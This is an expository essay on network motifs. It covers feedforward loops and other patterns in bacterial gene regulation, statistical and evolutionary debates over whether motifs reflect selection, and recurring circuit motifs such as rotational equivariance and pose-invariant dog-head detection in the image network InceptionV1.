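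Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the prediction in the *E. coli* system for digesting arabinose in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (2003). Here X is Crp, Y is AraC, and Z is the set of operons for taking up and digesting the sugar. Crp becomes active when it binds cAMP, a small molecule that builds up in the cell when glucose runs short. They used fluorescent proteins to follow the arabinose genes after adding cAMP and after removing it, and compared them with the operon for digesting lactose, which Crp also activates but without a feedforward loop. When cAMP was added, the arabinose genes responded about 20 minutes later than the lactose operon. When it was removed, they showed no extra delay. Irrelevant pulses of cAMP, which occur as *E. coli* passes from one growth condition to another, last about as long as the delay.

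The arabinose and lactose operons differ in more than the presence of a loop, so disabling Y is a sharper test. Alon's group later did this with the genes for the flagellum, the rotating filament with which *E. coli* swims. These genes form a coherent loop whose logic is close to OR. With OR logic, X alone can switch Z on, so Z starts without delay, and Y keeps Z on for a while after X becomes inactive. The flagellum genes stayed active for about an hour after the signal stopped, roughly the time it takes to build the flagellum's motor. In cells without a working gene for Y, they shut off immediately. Unlike an AND loop, which filters out brief signals, an OR loop therefore filters out brief interruptions of a signal.

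The arabinose system also shows why explanations of a motif's usefulness need caution. AraC represses its own gene, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that this speeds up its production and lets the cell start using arabinose sooner. But AraC is also part of a motif that delays expression of the arabinose genes. The two effects are compatible, because self-repression can bring AraC to its threshold K faster without removing the delay. Still, it is easy to propose a benefit for either a quick response or a cautious one. The delay has been measured, so it is much better supported than its proposed benefit.

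The delay can also change without any change to the wiring, because small molecules called effectors or inducers bind to many transcription factors and change the fraction of their molecules that are active. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (Yang, Rousseau and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed binding constant in such models with an effective one, equal to the constant divided by the active fraction. The same correction applies to K. If K is a fifth of Yst when every Y molecule is active, it is half of Yst when only 40% are, and the delay grows from 19 to 60 minutes. If fewer than 20% are active, Z never switches on. A cell can therefore use an inducer to change a loop's behaviour within minutes, without the mutation needed to change the promoter.

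### The incoherent feedforward loop

In the other common type of loop, X activates both Y and Z, and Y represses Z. After the signal arrives, Z rises without delay while Y accumulates. When Y reaches K, it reduces Z's production. If it stops production completely, Z decays to nothing, producing a pulse. With a 60-minute half-life for both proteins and K at half of Yst, Z would rise for an hour and then lose half its amount every hour.

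If Y reduces Z's production without stopping it, Z settles at a lower but positive level. With a tenfold reduction, Z first rises as though to a steady level ten times its final one, as with self-repression, and reaches half its final level in the same 4 minutes. K determines how far Z overshoots. With K at half of Yst, Z climbs to five times its final level before Y acts. With K at a tenth of Yst, Y acts after about 9 minutes, just as Z reaches its final level, and there is no overshoot. An incoherent loop can speed up any target gene, unlike self-repression, which speeds up only the transcription factor's own operon.

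According to the mathematical analysis in *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, all four types of incoherent feed-forward loop can speed up a response, but only in one direction, for example when the gene switches on. Ron Weiss and colleagues had built an incoherent loop from well-studied bacterial parts and observed the pulse, but it was still unclear whether a natural loop would behave the same way among the many other interactions in a cell.

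Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, examined the *E. coli* genes for digesting galactose. Crp activates both the operon for the galactose enzymes and the gene for GalS, which represses that operon. GalS detaches from the operon's promoter when it binds galactose or D-fucose, a similar sugar that *E. coli* cannot digest. The researchers grew cells on a little glucose and plenty of another sugar, mannose. Crp became active when the glucose ran out, and the researchers recorded the operon's fluorescence about every three minutes.

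Without D-fucose, the operon overshot its steady level, having reached half of it after 0.34 cell generations, which is between 15 and 31 minutes at the growth rates in these experiments. In each of three comparisons the response took about one generation or more:

- cells with enough D-fucose to keep GalS from repressing the operon effectively;
- the lactose operon, whose repressor is not under the control of Crp;
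- a version of the galactose promoter without the main binding site for GalS.

The results fit the theory well, but the response that the loop accelerated was small. Mangan and colleagues measured the operon's steady-state activity as 0.4 units with glucose present and 0.5 on mannose alone, with an error of about 0.1. With D-fucose it rose to 4.7, but the loop did not accelerate this response. To compare the shapes of the curves, they rescaled each response to run from 0 to 1, which hides this difference in size. They suggest that a quick rise to a low level prepares the cell to detect and import galactose if it appears, but they did not test whether the faster rise helps the cells grow.

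The mutated promoter also lacks the binding site for a second repressor, GalR, which affects the operon more strongly than GalS does. In cells without an inducer, deleting the gene for GalS raised the operon's activity from 0.6 to 1.6, while deleting the gene for GalR raised it to 3.9. But other genes do not seem to control GalR, and a repressor at a constant level lowers production from the start without making the rise faster. GalS accumulates after the glucose runs out, so it is still the better explanation for the faster rise. The experiment also shows that the loop can work as predicted inside a larger network, with a second repressor, sugar pumps whose activity depends on glucose and galactose, and enzymes that destroy the inducer.

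### Motifs with many target genes

Single-input modules, in which one transcription factor alone controls several operons, can switch genes on in a fixed order. Each operon responds when the regulator passes a threshold, and the thresholds can differ because the binding sites differ. Shen-Orr and colleagues simulated a module with thresholds at 10%, 50% and 80% of the regulator's maximum. If the regulator accumulates with a half-life of 60 minutes, the three operons switch on after about 9, 60 and 139 minutes. When production of the regulator stops, they switch off in the reverse order, from the 80% operon after 19 minutes to the 10% operon after 199.

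A module's operons often encode the parts of one structure or the enzymes of one chemical pathway. Their shared regulator keeps these proteins in fixed proportions, and the order of activation can prevent the cell from making a protein before the cell can use it. In one module, the regulator ArgR represses the operons for making arginine, so they switch on as its activity falls. When Alon's group removed arginine from the medium, these operons switched on minutes apart, in the order in which the pathway uses their enzymes.

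In dense overlapping regulons, many transcription factors control many operons in different combinations. One such region contains operons that *E. coli* regulates when a culture stops growing. It combines RpoS, a factor for that state, with others that respond to particular stresses and shortages. Each promoter turns several inputs into one output, so the region resembles a large array of logic gates. The arrows alone do not determine the output, because two promoters with the same regulators may combine them differently. Shen-Orr and colleagues note that understanding such a region requires knowing the rule at each promoter. A feedforward loop has the same ambiguity, since its inputs may be combined by AND or OR, but with only two inputs researchers can work through the possibilities.

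### What the timing depends on

Delays, pulses and faster responses all depend on proteins taking time to accumulate and decay. Each response time above is proportional to 1/α, so all of these times would be zero if proteins reached their steady levels instantly. An AND loop would switch on as soon as its signal arrived, and an incoherent loop would go straight to its final level without a pulse. Self-repression would have no slow rise to speed up, and the operons of a single-input module would all switch on together.

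Feedforward loops need a difference in timing between their two routes from X to Z. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) gives each route its own explicit lag, and attributes the loops' essential behaviour to the difference between the lags and to the logic with which Z combines its inputs. In the arabinose and galactose systems, the indirect route lags because the cell needs time to build up AraC or GalS. Another source of lag could produce the same behaviour, as long as the lags of the two routes still differed.

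Some functions of these circuits concern steady levels and would work without any lag. One is the combinatorial logic of dense overlapping regulons, since a promoter can respond to a combination of inputs however slowly they change. *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (2008) reports another in the galactose loop, a non-monotonic input function, in which a gene's activity rises and then falls as its input signal gets stronger. An incoherent loop can produce this if a weak signal activates Z but only a stronger one produces enough Y to repress Z, so that Z is most active at an intermediate signal.

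## Does a pattern's frequency show that it was selected for a function?

Milo and colleagues introduced network motifs as a way to uncover the design principles of complex networks. Since nobody designs a living cell's network, a design principle there would have to come from natural selection. Cells with the pattern would have left more descendants because of what the pattern does. Calling a motif a design principle therefore makes three claims: the pattern is more frequent than ordinary causes would make it, it does something useful where it occurs, and selection established it because of that use.

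The counts are direct evidence only about how frequent a pattern is. The experiments on the arabinose and galactose genes are evidence about how the loops in those two systems are used, but they don't show how the loops arose. A pattern can be common because ordinary mutations keep creating it, and a pattern that occurs only once can be indispensable.

### More frequent than what?

The randomized networks of the 2002 survey keep each node's number of incoming and outgoing arrows and scramble nearly everything else. If some other regularity shaped the real network, the scrambling destroys it too, so the effects of that regularity can look like motifs. *Comment on “Network Motifs”* (Artzy-Randrup and colleagues, 2004) raised this objection in *Science* and demonstrated it with artificial networks.

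Their main example was the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, where neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect than distant ones. They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and drew arrows between them at random, without favouring any pattern. The probability of an arrow fell with distance along a bell curve. They then ran the usual test against 2,000 randomized versions. The feedforward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern, which the survey had reported as motifs of the worm's nervous system, all had Z-scores above 2. The artificial network also reproduced the worm's profile of three-node patterns fairly well.

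Networks with short arrows have many feedforward loops because short arrows tend to close triangles. If A has arrows to B and C, both lie near A and so probably near each other, which makes an arrow between them more likely. In a grid of 10,000 nodes where each node can reach only the 400 nodes around it, if A has arrows to both B and C, the chance that B is close enough to reach C is 9/16 (3/4 horizontally times 3/4 vertically). If it is, an arrow from B to C is 25 times as likely as it would be if arrows could end anywhere on the grid. The network therefore has about 25 × 9/16, or 14, times as many feedforward loops as a randomized version.

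Distance between genes matters much less in a transcription network, and Artzy-Randrup and colleagues agree that a null model based on distance would be unsuitable there. But the way a network grew can have a similar effect. They grew networks by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. When every arrow ran from the older node to the newer one, the feedforward loop was always significantly more common than in the randomized networks. When they chose the directions at random, it was significantly rarer. Someone who saw only the finished networks would conclude that evolution had favoured the loop in one case and selected against it in the other, although neither network had undergone selection.

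They thought ecologists could learn even less from the test. Who eats whom depends largely on each species' place in the food chain, so we should expect a real food web to differ from one in which predators eat at random.

Alon's group replied in the same issue with *Response to comment on “network motifs”* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004). A month later, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, Itzkovitz and Alon calculated how many copies of each small pattern would appear in networks where the chance of a connection depends only on distance. Their formulas confirm that such networks have motifs. In a large enough one, every pattern with at least as many arrows as nodes becomes a motif, whereas most real networks are enriched in only some of these patterns.

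Comparing two patterns with each other gives a sharper test. Three nodes joined by three one-way arrows form either a feedforward loop or a circle. Of the eight ways to point the arrows, six make a feedforward loop and two make a circle. If distance affects whether two nodes connect but not which way the arrow points, there should be three feedforward loops for every circle, however the probability of connection falls with distance. Among the worm's strong connections, those with at least five synapses, Itzkovitz and Alon report 40 feedforward loops and no circles. If the expected ratio were three to one, 40 independent triangles would all be feedforward loops about once in 100,000 trials, though real triangles share arrows and are not fully independent.

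But the worm's arrows have a preferred direction. Sensory neurons are mostly in the head, and signals travel from them towards the motor neurons. When Itzkovitz and Alon biased their model towards one direction, circles became rare, and the most extreme bias made them impossible, so a lack of circles is not evidence against this version of the geometric explanation. For patterns without mutual arrows, they found that the worm's full network, including its weak connections, resembles the strongly biased model. The model cannot explain why so many neurons connect to each other in both directions, and it does not fit the strong connections. They compared the counts of two four-node patterns whose nodes have the same numbers of arrows. The ratio of one count to the other is 0.8 in the biased model and 0.84 in the full network, but only 0.08 among the strong connections.

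The mismatch shows only that distance and direction do not explain everything. Itzkovitz and Alon take it as a sign that biological function also shaped the strong connections, but the unexplained part might come from another rule of development, such as certain types of neuron connecting to certain others, without any selection for the patterns themselves.

### How reliable is the test?

Even with a suitable null model, the probability can be miscalculated. Many studies since 2002 obtain it from the Z-score by assuming that the randomized counts follow a bell curve. Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, constructed networks in which the counts follow quite different curves, including one with several peaks, and found irregular curves for real bacterial networks too. They cite a study of fruit-fly proteins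 that reported Z-scores of up to 2,011.9. On a bell curve, that score gives a probability of about 10^−878,959. But only a finite number of networks share the real one's numbers of arrows, and the real network is one of them, so the probability cannot be smaller than one divided by that number. For the fruit-fly network, Fodor and colleagues calculate that this limit is 10^−20,538.

The randomized networks can also be too similar to one another. The usual programs make each one from the last by a limited number of swaps, so they may sample only a few clusters of similar networks. Fodor and colleagues ran this procedure four times on an *E. coli* network with 1,620 nodes and 3,885 arrows, making 10,000 randomized networks each time. The estimated probability for the same pattern ranged from 0.011 to 10^−29 across the four runs.

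There are more than 1.5 million connected patterns of six nodes, so a search that tests them all should find, by chance alone, one or two with a probability of one in a million. The usual corrections require reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities, which motif-finding programs do not provide. The pattern counts are also not independent. In the randomized *E. coli* networks, Fodor and colleagues found two patterns whose counts had a correlation of −0.999. Some programs also report a pattern's share of all connected groups of its size instead of its count, and the two measures can disagree. In one constructed example, a pattern can be unusually common by count only if it is unusually rare by share.

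These criticisms apply less to the 2002 results than to many later studies. Alon's group did not assume a bell curve and tested only 212 patterns of three and four nodes, about two of which would pass a 1% threshold by chance. *E. coli* has far more feedforward loops than the group's null model predicts, but this does not show that the model accounts for every ordinary cause of feedforward loops.

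To fix this, Fodor and colleagues propose counting "anchored motifs." They choose one position in the pattern, such as the top node of a feedforward loop, and then count, for each node in the network, the copies in which that node occupies the position. Under a simple null model, the distribution of each node's count is known, so researchers can calculate probabilities without assuming a bell curve. Fodor and colleagues demonstrated this only for three-node patterns and left a more realistic biological null model to later work.

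### Finding motifs by compression

Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, proposed a more thorough change, which is to accept a set of patterns as motifs if using them shortens the complete description of the network. If a network has many copies of one pattern, its description is shorter when it defines the pattern once and lists where it appears, just as a file-compression program saves space by storing a repeated phrase once and noting where it occurs.

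Their program replaces copies of patterns with single nodes, called supernodes. It then adds up the bits needed to record the smaller network, the patterns used, which nodes are supernodes, and any other details needed to rebuild the original exactly. These details can take many bits. For example, if a neuron sends two arrows to a supernode that stands for four neurons, the program has to record which two receive them. There are six possibilities, so this takes about 2.6 bits. The program keeps a pattern only if it saves more bits than it adds.

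This solves several of the problems with the usual test. There are 9,576 connected patterns of three to five nodes, so naming one takes about 13 bits, which act as a penalty for searching through so many. The program evaluates the patterns together, so it doesn't count the same arrows toward two overlapping patterns. It also doesn't need randomized networks to judge significance. If a description with motifs is K bits shorter than the best description without them, the probability of saving that much by chance is at most about 2^−K, or about one in a million for a saving of 20 bits.

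Bénichou and colleagues applied the method to connectomes, which are complete wiring diagrams of a nervous system or a brain region. The connectomes came from *C. elegans* at several stages of development, brain regions of larval and adult fruit flies, a marine ragworm, and the tadpole larva of a sea squirt. All of them were compressible, so none was purely random. Most had motifs, but the method found no significant evidence of motifs in the smallest ones. The motifs were typically dense, with many connections among a few neurons.

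The method also selects its own null model, but from only four options. These keep either the total number of arrows or each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows, and they either treat mutual arrows separately or do not. None includes the neurons' positions, so although the method is a good remedy for unreliable probabilities, it does not answer Artzy-Randrup and colleagues' objection about the worm. Neurons that connect mainly to their neighbours also form dense groups, so the motifs found by compression could still result from the neurons' positions.

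### Does the wiring fix the function?

A motif's wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is, how fast each protein accumulates, or how a gene combines its inputs. In 2006 Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark tested how much this matters for the bi-fan, the most enriched four-node pattern in *E. coli*. They used equations to model the levels of transcription factors, messenger RNA and protein in five variants of the pattern, based on bi-fans reported in yeast, and gave them steady and pulsed inputs. With biologically plausible parameters, they found no characteristic behaviour, and different choices of parameters and internal structure could produce opposite responses. One shared function is therefore unlikely to explain why *E. coli* has 203 bi-fans, although each may do something useful.

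Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner examined the question more systematically in 2015. They used a simplified model of three genes, each either on or off, in which a gene's next state depends on the current states of all three. A gene's rule assigns on or off to each of the eight combinations of states, so there are 256 possible rules per gene and 256³, or nearly 17 million, possible circuits. Payne and Wagner computed the behavior of every circuit and found that wiring and function were loosely linked. The number of different patterns of gene activity that a single wiring could produce ranged from 12 to nearly 30,000, and most patterns could come from more than one wiring.

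In 2016 Sebastian Ahnert and Thomas Fink found a closer link between wiring and behaviour. They used the same sort of on-off model but compared general features of the circuits' behaviour, such as how many different end states a circuit can settle into and how evenly its starting states lead to them. Wiring predicted these features quite well, and the features corresponded closely to how common the 13 three-node patterns are in real gene networks and nervous systems. This links wiring to frequency, but it does not show that cells benefit from the features.

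Lim, Tang and their co-workers (2009) searched all possible networks of three enzymes for ones that could adapt, meaning that their output responds to a stimulus and then returns to its earlier level. Only two core designs did this robustly, a negative feedback loop and an incoherent feedforward loop, each with a particular arrangement of the third node. This is compatible with Payne and Wagner's result, because few wirings can do a demanding task reliably even though a given wiring can do many things when its rules and parameters are free to vary. Finding an incoherent loop in a cell therefore makes adaptation a reasonable hypothesis, but one that still needs testing in that cell.

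A motif's behaviour also depends on the connections around it. *Emergence of dynamic properties in network hypermotifs* (Adler and Medzhitov, 2022) examines how motifs join to form larger circuits. Two feedforward loops can share one or two nodes in 12 different ways. Bacteria combine feedforward loops with several outputs to switch genes off in the order they were switched on, and *Bacillus subtilis* links the loops in a cascade to activate genes in successive waves as it forms spores. Joining motifs can also suppress a behaviour that one of them would show alone.

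Adler and Medzhitov compared combinations of motifs in real networks with those in randomized networks that had the same numbers of the smaller patterns, so an excess of a combination is not just a result of having many motifs. In *E. coli*, self-regulation often occurs at the middle node of a feedforward loop, as with AraC in the arabinose system. Counting feedforward loops and self-regulating genes separately would miss this preferred arrangement.

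### Selection or by-product?

Alon's argument that selection produced the motifs relies on how easily mutations remove arrows from a network. The University of Helsinki's *Lecture 5* (2009), a set of slides on his textbook, explains that changing a single DNA letter in a promoter can stop a transcription factor from binding there. Mutations would therefore soon remove arrows that did not help the cell, so a pattern that remains common must contain arrows that selection has preserved.

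This argument is stronger evidence that selection preserved each arrow than that it preserved the whole pattern. Crp activates the arabinose genes when glucose is scarce, and AraC activates them when arabinose is present. Selection could preserve both arrows for these responses, even if the delay that the pattern produces were useless. Only the arrow from Crp to AraC would then need a further explanation. Mutations can also create binding sites, so a pattern's frequency depends partly on how often it arises.

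Gene duplication is one way patterns can become common. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the copy initially has the same promoter and makes the same protein, so it has the same arrows. Copying a transcription factor that regulates two operons immediately produces a bi-fan. Copying a factor that regulates itself and one operon produces two factors that regulate each other and the operon. If a mutation then removes one of the two arrows between the factors, a feedforward loop remains.

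In 2006 Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg simulated genomes in which genes and binding sites were duplicated, deleted and mutated at random, and compared the resulting networks with data from yeast. Although the simulation did not select for feedforward loops, they became more common than in randomized networks, and Cordero and Hogeweg called them a side effect of genome evolution. The same year, Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde asked whether motifs might be spandrels, a term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had borrowed from architecture in 1979 for biological features that arise as by-products of something else and may acquire a use later.

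Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner had reached a conclusion more favourable to selection in 2003. They found that most types of circuit in *E. coli* and yeast had arisen many times independently, rather than through the copying of one or a few whole ancestral circuits. Biologists usually infer that a solution works well when unrelated lineages repeatedly arrive at it, as birds and bats did with wings. But the result excludes only the copying of whole circuits. If random changes to single genes and binding sites often create feedforward loops, as in Cordero and Hogeweg's simulations, those loops would have independent origins even without selection for a function.

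Conservation between species might show whether a motif was selected. If a motif works as a unit and selection maintains it, related species should tend to keep its genes together. Aurélien Mazurie, Samuel Bottani and Massimo Vergassola tested this in 2005 by comparing baker's yeast with four related species. They found no particular pressure to preserve the patterns. Where enough was known about the biology, the important regulation happened after transcription, outside the motif. They thought that motifs fail to behave as units because they overlap heavily with each other and with the rest of the network. However, their comparison tracked which genes were present in each species, and a species can keep all three genes of a loop while losing a regulatory link between them, or the reverse. The comparison is good evidence against strong selection on yeast motifs in general, but weak evidence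 about any one loop.

Fodor and colleagues argue more broadly that selection cannot favour motifs, citing simulations in which a motif's statistical significance is unstable as the network evolves. The conclusion does not follow, because selection acts on what a particular loop does for the cell that carries it, and the loop's Z-score in the whole network has no effect on the cell. The instability makes frequency a poor guide to selection, but it does not show that selection was absent.

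Simulated evolution can show whether selection can produce motifs. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved electronic logic circuits and small neural networks, keeping the versions that performed best on a task. With a fixed goal, the networks solved the task but had no clear modules or motifs. When Kashtan and Alon repeatedly switched between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways, the networks evolved separate modules and network motifs, and adapted quickly after each switch. Both conditions selected for performance, and neither selected for motifs directly. Selection for performance was therefore not enough by itself to produce the motifs, which depended on how the goals changed. Organisms also face changing combinations of similar problems, but the simulation cannot show that this is why their networks contain motifs.

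In 2019, Kun Xiong, Alex Lancaster, Mark Siegal and Joanna Masel ran a more specific test by simulating the evolution of gene networks with realistic binding sites and random fluctuations in gene activity. They compared populations selected for ignoring brief, misleading signals with control populations that were not. Working feedforward loops evolved readily under that selection but not in the controls, which supports the explanation Alon's group proposed for the coherent loop with AND logic. But a different pattern, a four-node diamond in which a fast and a slow route meet at the same target, also evolved as a filter. When the only disturbances were fluctuations inside the cell, the diamond evolved but the feedforward loop did not.

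The simulations make selection a credible cause of some feedforward loops, especially those that filter brief signals, but they do not identify which loops in a real bacterium arose that way. In 2004, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested that, once networks from enough organisms were available, researchers could test whether distantly related species tend to use the same motif to control the same function, such as the production of a particular protein. Such a tendency would be much better evidence of selection than a high count in one species, provided the loops had arisen separately and the mutations producing them were not just the most common ones.

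## Which patterns recur in image-recognition networks, and why?

Biologists have to infer how a network motif became common, because the evolution that produced it happened long ago. Neural-network researchers know the rule that set every weight, and they can train another network under different conditions to see whether a pattern reappears. Most of what they know about circuit motifs in vision comes from InceptionV1 and the three motifs that *Zoom In* listed: equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition. Of these, equivariance has by far the most evidence.

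### Rotated copies of one detector

A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g x) = g f(x)

A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(g x) = g f(x), where g acts on the input on the left side and on the output of f on the right. The standard example is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. If a photograph shifts to the right, the activity in each hidden layer also shifts to the right, apart from small errors at the borders and in layers that shrink the image. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, so that f(g x) = f(x).

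For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues take x to be the image around one position and f(x) to be the list of ten responses. Let g be a rotation by 36°, a tenth of a turn. It acts on the image by rotating it, and on the list by moving each response along one place and the last response to the front. If only detector 3 responds to a curve, only detector 4 should respond after the curve has turned by 36°. The group checked this by rotating photographs that strongly activated one detector. As a photograph turned, that detector's response faded and its neighbour's grew.

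The equation holds only approximately. Ten evenly spaced detectors would sit at multiples of 36°, so no two would be 90° apart. Yet Olah and colleagues illustrate one circuit with four curve detectors that they describe as 90° apart, so either the spacing is uneven or the right angles are approximate. A network could also satisfy the equation without rotated copies, for example if rotating the image mixed the responses of several neurons in fixed proportions. The equivariance motif is narrower, since it requires separate neurons to detect transformed versions of the same thing.

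### Symmetric weights

If neurons are rotated copies of one another, the weights that produce them should be rotated copies too. Olah and colleagues classify the resulting circuits by whether their inputs and outputs change when the image rotates.

In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, inputs that respond the same way at any angle combine to form outputs that each detect a pattern at a particular angle. InceptionV1's texture-boundary detectors, for example, have two inputs that respond to fine or smooth texture at any angle, and only the arrangement of weights rotates from one detector to the next.

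In an equivariant-to-invariant circuit, units tuned to different orientations feed a unit whose response stays the same when the image rotates. InceptionV1 has colour-contrast detectors that respond to green on one side and purple on the other, each in its own orientation. The next layer combines them into a unit that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. The outward direction, in which green changes to purple, differs around the edge of the green spot, so the unit uses each detector at the part of the edge that matches its orientation. Because the detectors together cover the whole circle, rotating the image changes which ones are active but not the total. Olah and colleagues point out that these weights form the same pattern as those of the texture-boundary circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped.

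In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, inputs and outputs both change, and what matters is the angle between them. The connection from early to late curve detectors is of this kind. Consider a simplified version with four early and four late detectors, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. There are 16 connections. Suppose each weight depends only on the angle between the two detectors, being +1 if they share an orientation, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are at right angles:

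| | Late 0° | Late 90° | Late 180° | Late 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 0° | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Early 90° | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Early 180° | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Early 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Four numbers (+1, 0, −1, 0) now determine all 16 weights, because each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. This makes the layer equivariant. Suppose the early detectors respond with 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The late 0° detector receives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the other three receive zero or less, so they don't activate. Rotating the image by 90° changes the early responses to 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, so the late 90° detector receives 0.5 and the other three don't activate.

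In the real network, each entry in the table is a five-by-five grid of weights that rotates along with the detectors. The 16 grids hold 400 weights, which reduce to four grids and 100 weights if the symmetry is exact. With all ten detectors, 100 grids would reduce to ten. This reduction is the main reason to treat equivariance as a motif, since a researcher who understands one template understands the whole family. But Olah and colleagues chose these four detectors because their weights were clean, so other members of the family probably fit the template less well.

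One circuit can also be of different types for different transformations. Line detectors respond more strongly if the colour changes across the line, and less if it changes along the line. They do this using input from colour-contrast detectors of every hue. The circuit is equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation, since a line detector at each angle uses contrasts at the matching angle. It is equivariant-to-invariant for hue, since the line detector responds to contrast whatever the two colours are.

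### Other transformations, and missing members

Rotation is the most common variation in the early layers of InceptionV1, but the length of the cycle depends on the feature. Curve detectors repeat after a full turn, line detectors after half a turn and detectors of cross-hatched texture after a quarter, because a line or a hatch pattern looks the same before the turn is complete. Other families vary in other ways:

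- **Hue.** Some units detect one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, with a separate unit for each part of the colour wheel. They occur up to the seventh or eighth layer. Each excites the unit for its own hue in the next layer and inhibits those for slightly different hues.
- **Hue and rotation together.** A colour-contrast detector has both a hue and an angle. Moving its hue halfway round the colour wheel swaps the colours on its two sides, which is the same as turning the detector by 180°.
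- **Scale.** Circle detectors occur in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers.
- **Reflection.** In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, for example detectors for dog snouts, for S-shaped curves and for a person next to an animal.

Olah and colleagues extend the idea of equivariance to detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted dog heads, to human and dog versions of the same feature, and to units in another network that differ in camera perspective. They concede that these would not classically be called equivariance. No simple operation on a photograph lengthens a dog's snout, so the equation has no transformation g, and the units are just a family of similar detectors.

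Even in the clear cases, some families lack a member that the symmetry predicts, and individual units may have slightly different wiring or an exception that the template hides. Some of these gaps may come from looking at single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active directions, which researchers treat as features. Some features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that no neuron covered. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each orientation, plus a leftover feature that responded to both. When Gorton increased the pressure towards fewer active features, the leftover feature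 weakened and the other two grew stronger. Gorton describes this as a very early report built on examples, so it does not show that every gap would close.

Finding the families by hand is also slow. Gorton (2024) automated part of this work in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. The method takes one layer's activity in response to an image and learns features that also predict its activity for 32 versions of that image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). Each feature therefore comes with 32 predicted patterns of activity, and comparing them reveals its symmetry. Gorton found that curve features match themselves only after a 360° rotation, while a line feature also matches itself after 180°, as Olah and colleagues had concluded by inspection. Grouping features that were transformed versions of each other produced clusters that largely agreed with the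 families people had named. The agreement is useful because the method did not use their labels, but it covers only one layer of the same network.

### A network with compulsory copies

Olah and colleagues worried that researchers doing qualitative work might be fooling themselves, so they tested a prediction. If each of InceptionV1's rotated families consists of copies of a single template, a network forced to have copies should learn the same templates. Some network designs force this equivariance by giving equal weights to all pairs of neurons that stand in the same relation, which is the condition in the four-orientation table.

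One research group trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. Half of its neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. In the layer corresponding to the one with InceptionV1's curve detectors, the network learned detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp curves that stick out (which the group calls divots), and fur that parts in a particular direction. All four families also occur in InceptionV1.

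The design guaranteed families of 16, so the experiment tested only which features the families would detect. The result is good evidence that these features can be described as rotated copies of one template. It is weaker evidence that rotational symmetry explains why InceptionV1 has them, since a network that learns from photographs might find curves useful under almost any design, and the group had already seen curve detectors in four image networks. People also matched the features by eye. Nobody had tuned the network, which left its accuracy "abysmal", in the group's word, so the experiment does not show that building in rotated copies makes a good image classifier.

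### Unioning over cases

ImageNet requires a network to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for detecting dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace a circuit through four layers that detects a dog's head whichever way it faces. Each of the first three layers has units for left-facing dogs and mirrored units for right-facing ones. At every step the two sides inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. One pair of units detects a head with a neck, and head features excite each unit only when they are on the correct side of the neck. Both sides excite a unit in the fourth layer, which responds to a head facing either way.

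This last unit also uses position. Left-facing and right-facing heads excite it over areas that extend from its centre in different directions, so the snouts of both end up at the same point. More direct connections also run from parts of the head to the later detectors, bypassing the two pathways.

The network could have learned a cruder detector that responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. That detector would also ignore pose, but it would respond to a scrambled head too. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more careful solution. Their evidence in the essay is the pattern of weights, and they left the test of editing those weights to a later article.

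They also remark that the circuit has some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The reason is the mutual inhibition. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let ReLU be the rule that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. If each side subtracts the other in full and the final unit adds the results, its response is

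ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

At most one of the two terms is above zero, and their sum is the size of the difference between l and r. The outcome depends on how strong the inhibition is, and the table shows it for no inhibition, half-strength inhibition (with r/2 and l/2 subtracted), and full inhibition.

| l | r | None | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
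| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the unit responds most strongly to conflicting evidence. With inhibition at half strength it computes OR, and at full strength it computes XOR. Real weights can lie anywhere between, so "some XOR-like properties" is a better description than XOR. Suppressing the response to conflicting evidence makes sense at a single place in an image, where a head cannot face both ways. Two dogs facing each other in different parts of a photograph need not cancel out, because a convolutional network has a copy of the circuit at every position.

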